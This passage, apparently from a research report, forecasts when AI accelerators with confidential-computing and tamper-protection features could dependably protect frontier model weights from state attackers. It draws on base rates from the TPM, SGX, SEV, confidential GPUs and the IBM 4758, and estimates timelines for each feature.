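The last milestone, dependable use against a state with physical access, has no median time because none of the four technologies has reached it. The time they have gone without reaching it still provides some information. From the vendors' proposals to the end of 2026, it totals 55 technology-years: 26 for the TPM, 13 for SGX, 11 for SEV and 5 for confidential GPUs.

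Assume that each technology has the same chance of reaching the milestone in every year, at a rate r. The probability of seeing no success in T technology-years is then

P(no success) = e^(−rT)

The higher the rate, the more surprising it would be to see no success. The usual convention is to reject any rate at which the probability of such a record falls below 5%. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = 3.00, which is also the limit for zero events in the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference for physicists who count rare events. So the highest rate that survives is

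r = 3.00 / 55 = 5.5% a year

At that rate, the chance that a given technology reaches the milestone within three years is

1 − e^(−3 × 0.055) = 15%

If we count the TPM from the founding of its alliance in 1999 and GPUs from the first academic design in 2018, we get about 59 technology-years and a chance of 14%.

The 15% is an upper limit, so a forecaster's best guess should be lower. Treating all rates as equally likely before looking at the record gives one middle figure, about 5% for the three years. The Particle Data Group warns against taking that starting assumption for a reasonable belief, so the 5% is only a rough guide.

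### How far to trust the 15%

The four histories aren't independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. AMD's security processor both runs the company's firmware TPM and manages SEV's keys. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs rely on AMD's or Intel's TEE, and a single attack, TEE.fail, affected SGX, SEV and the GPUs. If the overlap makes the 55 technology-years equivalent to only half as many independent ones, the ceiling rises from 15% to 28%.

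Counting in years also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the "rule of three", by which 3/n approximates the upper limit after n independent trials with no event. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule needs at least 30 observations. Fifty-five technology-years would pass, but four technologies don't come close. With each technology as a single trial, the exact formula gives

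1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%

The record doesn't rule out that about half of all such technologies reach the milestone in the time these four have had.

A constant rate is doubtful too. Even for ordinary machines, the NIST handbook describes a failure rate that starts high, levels off and then rises as parts wear out. Here the rate must be zero until two years after a technology's first chip, the earliest that its use can count as dependable. Excluding the years before that point reduces the total to 41 technology-years and raises the ceiling to 20%. After that, the rate could rise as engineers learn from breaks, or fall if a company gives up a protection it already has, as Intel did when it dropped SGX's defence against replayed memory.

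The most serious problem is that most of these products weren't designed to stop a state. Intel and AMD exclude attacks on a running server's memory wiring from their threat models, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Discrete TPMs are a partial exception because their makers do design them to resist tampering. The record is therefore very weak evidence of how well a company that was trying to stop a state would do, and even the 15% may not be an upper limit for such a company.

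Leaving out projects that never reached customers, such as Microsoft's Palladium, creates an error in the other direction. Including them would add years without adding successes, which would lower the ceiling.

### A card designed to resist tampering

Adding a product whose designers did aim to stop physical attackers would address the most serious of these problems. The obvious candidates are hardware security modules, on which RAND based its proposed SL5 device. One of these, the IBM 4758, has an unusually well-documented history. It was a card for servers and PCs that held a processor, memory and encryption circuits in a sealed package, and it erased its secrets when it detected tampering.

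Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, dates the start of IBM's effort to 1983. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) traces the card back to Abyss, a 1980s research project meant to prevent software piracy. IBM had used the architecture since 1987, but Weingart reports that the older tamper protection was either not good enough for the certificate IBM wanted or impossible to manufacture. Yee recalls in *Secure Coprocessors Research* that IBM announced the 4758 in the summer of 1997, 14 years after the start date Weingart gives.

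A flexible sheet with four overlapping electrical circuits surrounded the card's electronics, so anyone cutting through was likely to break a circuit and trigger the erasure. Sensors also triggered it when they detected cold or radiation, which can make memory chips retain their contents. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues say the sealing trapped heat, which limited how fast the parts inside could run.

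In November 1998, the card received the first overall Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, according to Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*. Level 4 was the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the predecessor of the American standard that the STMicroelectronics TPM later met. A device had to withstand any physical attack the testing laboratory chose to try, and its maker had to supply a mathematical proof that the internal software was secure. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes almost 1,000 pages of documentation and a proof effort longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. Learning to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

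Three years later, two Cambridge researchers extracted the secret keys from a 4758 without defeating any of its physical defences. They used the programming interface of IBM's software for cash machines, which let users combine permitted commands in a way its designers had not foreseen. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* reports that the attack required 20 minutes with the card, one insider's permissions, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The software was supposed to prevent anyone acting alone from stealing the keys, so this counts as a break. IBM released a fix on February 5, 2002, about three months after the researchers published.

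NIST's *Certificate #35* covers only the hardware and the two lowest layers of code, and the fault was in an application on top of them. Execution integrity in the SL5 draft is supposed to prevent this kind of weakness.

### The calculation with one success

IBM's repair restarts the two years of dependable use, which then end in February 2004, 21 years after the project began. Counting the 4758 as a success against a state is generous. In November 2001, the University of Cambridge researchers knew of no physical attack on it. But Smith and colleagues had to negotiate with the laboratory and NIST over the smallest hole the card must detect, which depended on the drilling technology of the day. A state would not have been bound by that agreement or have published its results.

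If the card does count, the record becomes one success in 76 technology-years. The Particle Data Group's upper limit for one event is 4.74, so the highest rate is now

r = 4.74 / 76 = 6.2% a year

and the three-year ceiling is 17%. Adding a success has barely moved it, because the 4758 also added 21 years. The more useful change is at the other end. The corresponding lower limit for one event is 0.051, or 0.07% a year, so the record no longer allows a rate of zero. Between those two limits, the rate could still vary by a factor of more than 90.

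| Reference class | Successes | Technology-years | Highest yearly rate | Three-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four technologies | 0 | 55 | 5.5% | 15% |
| The four, without the years when success was impossible | 0 | 41 | 7.3% | 20% |
| The four and the IBM 4758, if it counts as a success | 1 | 76 | 6.2% | 17% |
| The four and the IBM 4758 up to 2004, if it doesn't | 0 | 76 | 3.9% | 11% |
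| The IBM 4758 alone | 1 | 21 | 23% | 49% |

The last row is the only class made up entirely of designers who were trying to resist physical attack, and its ceiling is about three times that of the original four. But the table includes the 4758 because it succeeded and omits the earlier security modules that failed. Early modules erased their keys when somebody opened the lid, and later ones had light sensors or a block of resin around the electronics. The Cambridge account describes ways to get past the lid and the resin. A fair class of hardware security modules would include these older designs, which would lower its ceiling to well below 49%.

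The choice of reference class matters more than the arithmetic. These figures are good evidence against expecting dependable hardware within three years by default, but a planner can't use them to determine whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

### Software took 15 to 20 years

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985), the source of the 17-year average for software, provides a much broader reference class. Shaw, a software engineering researcher, summarises its finding as 15 to 20 years from formulating a concept to having it ready for wide use.

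For security hardware, the closest comparison is the time from the first academic idea to general availability. That took about 13 years for the TPM, 15 for SGX, 18 for SEV and 5.5 for confidential GPUs, with a median of 14. The IBM 4758 also took 14 years, counted from the start of IBM's work. Most of the hardware therefore took about as long as the software, or slightly less. The GPUs took much less time, but their count starts in 2018, when the CPU makers had already done much of the work.

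The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Pfleeger (1998) objects that the technologies in the study are hard to compare, since they range from Unix and the programming language Smalltalk-80 to a US Air Force regulation. Researchers have still kept using the method. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, found 242 citations and several later applications, including one that follows robotic systems over 20 years.

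For any part of the SL5 draft that no manufacturer has proposed to sell, it is better to count from the first idea. If the accelerator check on the order of operations dates from Ascend-CC in 2024 and takes as long as the four earlier technologies did, it would go on general sale between about 2030 and 2042, with a median of 2038.

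## Whether the base rate applies to AI weight security

The SL5 Task Force wants American AI companies to have the option of adopting SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A pessimist could use the four histories to argue that the hardware won't be dependable in time:

1. SL5 needs accelerators that protect the weights even from a state that controls the host or has physical access to the machine.
2. Hardware of this kind has taken a decade or more to become dependable, and only against weaker attackers than a state.
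3. AI accelerators don't differ from the earlier products in any way that would make them much quicker to perfect.
4. Therefore, dependable hardware for SL5 is unlikely by the end of 2029.

The second premise fits the record. SGX needed at least 12 years from Intel's proposal to become dependable against software attacks, and SEV will need more than 12. But their makers weren't trying to stop a state, so these delays are weak evidence of how long a company that is trying would take. IBM did design the 4758 to resist physical attack, and took 14 years to bring it to market. The first and third premises are easier to challenge.

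### How much of SL5 depends on new chips

RAND (2024) gives three examples of measures against the most capable attackers: physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks, and an HSM-like device for machine learning. Only the device requires hardware that nobody sells. In its level 5 benchmark, RAND also avoided measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown.

Bandwidth limits can achieve a lot without new chips. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed the lead author of the RAND study. Nevo suggested that researchers could run any code they liked on the weights if the server returned only about 100 bits a second. At that rate, the time needed to copy out a two-terabyte model would be

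(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 100 bits per second = 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 5,000 years.

This would suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to be a primary use of SL5. The company they have in mind is close to automating AI research, and its model is worth more inside the company than as a product. A company with millions of customers couldn't work this way. If it allowed each of a million simultaneous users 100 bits a second, the whole model could get out in under two days.

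A bandwidth limit also does nothing about somebody who is already in the room with the machines. Nevo gave an example of how hard it is to rely on staff. If a company has 50 employees with full access to the weights, and each is 98% certain not to steal them, the chance that none of them will is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

which leaves a 64% chance of at least one thief. The SL5 draft requires two people to be present at all times. If a theft needs two dishonest employees, the risk falls to 26%, and with only ten people it falls to under 2%. These figures assume that one employee's honesty tells us nothing about another's, whereas a state that has recruited one person can use that person to recruit a second. Still, a small staff and a two-person rule could reduce the risk by far more than most chip features would.

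The first premise is therefore strong for a company that wants to sell access to its model, but weaker for one that keeps the model in a sealed building. The SL5 draft requires the new accelerator features even in a sealed building. Without them, the company would have to provide its eight independent layers by other means.

### What the forecasters expected

RAND's longest forecast was that the necessary measures might take significant time, for example five years, to develop, implement and deploy. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* put this slightly more firmly, saying the measures could take five years to implement. RAND also doubted that anyone would start without being asked. Half of the five years from 2024 to 2029 has passed, and neither RAND's proposed device nor an accelerator with all five features is on sale.

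RAND also published a shorter forecast. It listed eight urgent recommendations and judged most of them feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority. Confidential computing was last on the list, and RAND marked it as harder than the others, so RAND did not promise that it would be ready within a year. Elsewhere in the study, RAND called confidential computing feasible "in the near term".

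That forecast was about half right. NVIDIA had declared confidential computing on a single H100 generally available a month before RAND published, though that August Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris it wasn't really ready. A year later, a company could rent a confidential H100 and protect a small model from the operator's software, but it couldn't properly protect a leading model, because leading models run on several GPUs and the H100 doesn't encrypt the links between them.

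Companies have continued to work on protecting model weights through confidential inference. A design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treats this as one of the two aspects of confidential inference, along with protecting the customer's data. In March 2026, Corvex launched a product for running models on other companies' clouds. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* repeats the claim that the product keeps weights encrypted within GPU memory. That can't be literally true on an H100, whose memory holds them unencrypted. The product also relies on Intel's TDX, and the TEE.fail attack had defeated TDX's attestation five months earlier.

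The forecast has so far failed by RAND's own standard, because RAND made protection against physical attack a condition for relying on confidential computing at level 4.

The SL5 Task Force's timeline is a goal rather than a prediction. In May 2025, its co-leader Thiergart said in *Security* that the group wanted AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart 2025). Thiergart thought the work was probably about three years late but could still succeed. The draft standard of March 2026 gives 2028 or 2029, so the goal may have slipped by up to a year and a half. To explain the urgency, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

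The draft also says that a company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. A company can change its rules or disconnect a network in six months, but it can't design new accelerators that quickly and would struggle to replace a large fleet of them. A company therefore has this option only if it has already bought suitable accelerators, perhaps years before deciding whether it needs them.

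The most ambitious plan would have the US government do much of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two- to three-year national programme to coordinate work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. The government would start with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

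Even if this programme finished on time, the chips might not be ready. Nevo wants the hardware research to reach at least "Technology Readiness Level 5" on a nine-level scale. Level 5 means a component has worked in realistic test conditions, while level 9 means a product has been proven in use. The programme also doesn't seem to have begun in the form Nevo describes. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

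### Why it might go faster this time

SL5 hardware doesn't need to be widely adopted, because a few very rich AI companies could write security features into their accelerator orders and use them as soon as the chips arrived. They wouldn't have to wait for widespread adoption, which took the TPM 14 years, so the time earlier hardware took to reach default use is a poor guide to how long SL5 will take.

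Wealth doesn't guarantee demand for security hardware, however. Nevo points out that an AI company suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind them. A manufacturer that can sell every accelerator it makes also has little reason to delay a chip for one customer's security team.

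The government could change these incentives. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that compares the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. According to the report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If the government can hold back a model, it could also make approval depend on how well the company protects its weights.

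An SL5 accelerator is easier to secure than SGX or SEV in some respects. Those products had to protect almost any customer's software on a processor the attacker was also using. An accelerator is a separate chip from the host, so it shares fewer circuits with the attacker's software. Inside a weight enclave, it would run only signed code from one company, and Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming there.

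The advantage is greatest for inference, which repeats much the same operations for every request. Researchers who train models or study their internals are constantly writing new code that somebody has to check and sign. A first SL5 accelerator that only ran finished models would be much easier to build, but it would not meet all of the draft's requirements.

NVIDIA also releases new accelerators roughly every year, although some are revisions of an existing design. It went from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin in under four years. A feature that misses one generation is therefore delayed by about two years, whereas almost four years passed between AMD's first chips with SEV and its first with SNP.

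But frequent releases leave little time for testing. By the time a chip has passed the two-year test for dependable use, AI companies will be buying its successor. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by reusing the same security circuits in each generation, so that the circuits build up a track record while the rest of the chip changes.

### Why it might take just as long

The calendar is the biggest obstacle to the 2029 date, since nobody can add the security features to a finished chip. Suppose an AI company persuades a manufacturer to add the features at the start of 2027. A rough timetable might look like this:

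| Step | Time needed | Basis | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | 3 years | Assumption for a complex new processor | Start of 2030 |
| Software ready for production | 1.5 years | The H100's delay | Mid-2031 |
| Routine use without an unrepaired break | 2 years | Definition of dependable use | Mid-2033 |

The timetable leaves no time to repair a security break, so 2033 is optimistic for a design that starts now. NVIDIA could add circuits to the H100 late in its development only because it could reuse so much earlier work. But a manufacturer might already have started such a design without announcing it.

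Working backwards gives a similar answer. To be dependable by the end of 2029, a chip's protections must be ready for production by the end of 2027. NVIDIA began delivering Rubin in August 2026. If Rubin's confidential mode takes as long to become ready as the H100's did, it will be ready in early 2028, slightly too late. A later accelerator has almost no chance of meeting the 2027 deadline. The Task Force could still reach its own goal, because a company can have the option of using a chip before anyone has shown it to be dependable.

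States are also much stronger attackers than the researchers who produced most of the published breaks. RAND reports that the American military budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI has suggested China has more than 175,000 hackers. National security experts told RAND that most of the operations they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A new accelerator could therefore go its two years without a published break even if a state was already reading its memory.

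Security features also slow accelerators, which customers buy for their speed. Encrypting links has turned out to have little effect on speed, but encrypting memory is harder because a leading accelerator reads several terabytes from it every second. Tamper protection makes cooling harder, as IBM found with the 4758, and a modern accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat. Engineers would have to surround the chip and its memory with sensors and still let that heat out.

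RAND found that its experts disagreed most about measures that greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. A company might well buy an accelerator with every security feature and then leave off the ones that slow work down, just as many owners left their TPMs off.

### AI on both sides

AI could shorten the design work considerably. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks, so the formal proofs that RAND's level 5 requires for key hardware should no longer take years of specialist labour.

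Proofs would help more with some of the failures in the four histories than with others. Trying to prove that nobody can write to AMD's reverse map table during setup might have exposed the flaw behind RMPocalypse, because the proof would have failed. But a proof covers only the attacks in its threat model, so a proof of SGX's server encryption would not have stopped TEE.fail, which used a kind of attack that Intel had excluded.

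Attackers can use the same models to look for security flaws. In May 2025, Thiergart described the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel as a new milestone. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which most AI servers run. Models have become far more capable since then. Constantin reported in December 2026 that AI companies had told the National Security Agency they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power.

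An advance of that kind would threaten all five features, because they all depend on encryption or digital signatures. The damage would depend on which methods failed and whether the chips could switch to others. A manufacturer that builds its signature method permanently into an accelerator's circuits would risk having to replace the accelerator, much as the industry had to replace TPM 1.2.

Whether AI helps the defender or the attacker depends largely on when they use it. Before a chip goes to the factory, the manufacturer can use AI to search the complete design for flaws and fix any it finds. The attacker usually has to work without that design. Once the chip is in use, the manufacturer can no longer change its circuits, but the attacker can try again with each better AI model.

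Even flaws that firmware can fix take time to repair, because manufacturers have to test each update, as they did for SGX. AI may speed up some of that testing, but Nevo expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because defenders must first have the tools evaluated and approved.

AI will therefore probably shorten the time from proposal to sale, and it should improve the first version of a new chip. But it may lengthen the time from sale to dependable use, because more frequent discoveries of flaws make it harder for a chip to go two years without an unrepaired break. The attacks on SNP in 2026 don't show whether this has started, since a single laboratory's interest could explain most of them.

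### Could any system stop a state?

If the sceptics among RAND's experts are right that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states, no amount of development time will be enough. Forecasters of SL5 hardware could then predict only when chips with certain features will go on sale.

Some simple arithmetic shows what these sceptics have to believe. SL5 requires eight independent layers and should plausibly stop most top-priority operations. If an attacker has the same chance p of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all eight is p⁸. Stopping more than half of the operations requires

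p⁸ < 0.5, so p < 0.917

Each layer would need to stop the attacker only about 8% of the time. Even if a state could defeat each layer 90% of the time, it would get through all eight only 43% of the time.

The sceptics' best reply is that the layers won't be independent. An attacker who bribes an employee who has access to the machines may get past the guards, locks and inspections all at once. A manufacturer's engineer who works for a foreign state could weaken several protections in the same chip. If eight layers amount to only two independent ones, and the state has a 90% chance of defeating each, the operation succeeds 81% of the time.

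The central question is therefore whether the layers of protection are independent, and better accelerators could help make them so. A chip that protects the weights without relying on the guards or the CPU can still work when those fail. The sceptics may still be right about a determined state with unlimited time, but a system can meet SL5 without stopping every operation. Their view is a good reason to doubt any claim that a finished system meets SL5, but it is less of a reason to avoid building one.

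### An estimate for each feature

The five features have very different starting points, so a single base rate would obscure large differences between them. The table gives rough ranges for how long after the end of 2026 an accelerator with each feature will be on general sale, assuming that at least one large manufacturer decides to build the feature soon.

| Feature | Nearest precedent | What is still missing | Years to general sale |
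|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | TPM and the H100 | Proof of which machine the accelerator is in, without trusting the CPU | 1 to 3 |
| Encrypted interconnects | NVLink on Blackwell | Fast encrypted traffic between racks that bypasses the CPU | 1 to 3 |
| Device-controlled memory isolation | SEV-SNP and Ascend-CC | A commercial accelerator that controls the isolation itself | 2 to 5 |
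| Execution integrity, for inference | Ascend-CC | A practical check on sequences of operations | 1 to 4 |
| Execution integrity, for training and research | IBM 4758 and Ascend-CC | A check that copes with constantly changing code | 3 to 15 |
| Tamper protection | IBM 4758 | A sealed package for a hot, fast chip and its memory | 6 to 15 |

The root of trust and the encrypted links have the shortest ranges because NVIDIA already sells most of both. The remaining work mostly extends existing designs, and similar work on the H100 took NVIDIA about two years from announcement to general availability.

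Memory isolation needs a larger change, but the Ascend-CC prototype suggests that a manufacturer could add it without an entirely new architecture. AMD took almost five years to go from promising protection against a hostile hypervisor to selling a chip designed to provide it, so about five years is a reasonable upper end for the range.

Execution integrity could arrive early for inference because one approach doesn't need the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues note that an AI company can merge and verify its operations itself, though this makes the software more complicated. For training and research, the upper end of the range is based on how long the earlier hardware took to go from first idea to general sale. The attack on the 4758's cash-machine software is a reason for caution.

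The time estimate for tamper protection has the longest range and is the least certain. IBM took 14 years to produce a card that runs much cooler and slower than AI hardware. The US government may have better methods, and Nevo proposes that it share some of the anti-tamper technology it has kept to itself, which could shorten the work by years.

An accelerator with all five features can't go on sale until the slowest of them is ready, which suggests a date between 2032 and 2041. A company could have the other features between about 2028 and 2031 if it relied on guarded rooms instead of tamper protection and used the accelerators only for inference. This is the most realistic route to the Task Force's goal, but it would leave out part of the draft standard, and the company would still depend on its staff to stop physical attacks.

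Dependable use would come later still. SGX took about ten years from its first chips to become dependable against software attacks, and SNP will take almost eight at best. The minimum is two years, so a sensible allowance is two to ten years after general sale. For the inference-only version, that puts dependable use between 2030 and 2041, and only against attackers without physical access to the hardware.

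These ranges suggest perhaps a one in three chance that an AI company will be able to buy accelerators for the inference-only version by the end of 2029, and about a 5% chance for accelerators with all five features. The base rate alone is compatible with either a 2% or a 20% chance that hardware will become dependable against a state attacker within three years, but the time needed to design a chip and test it in use makes 2% much more plausible.
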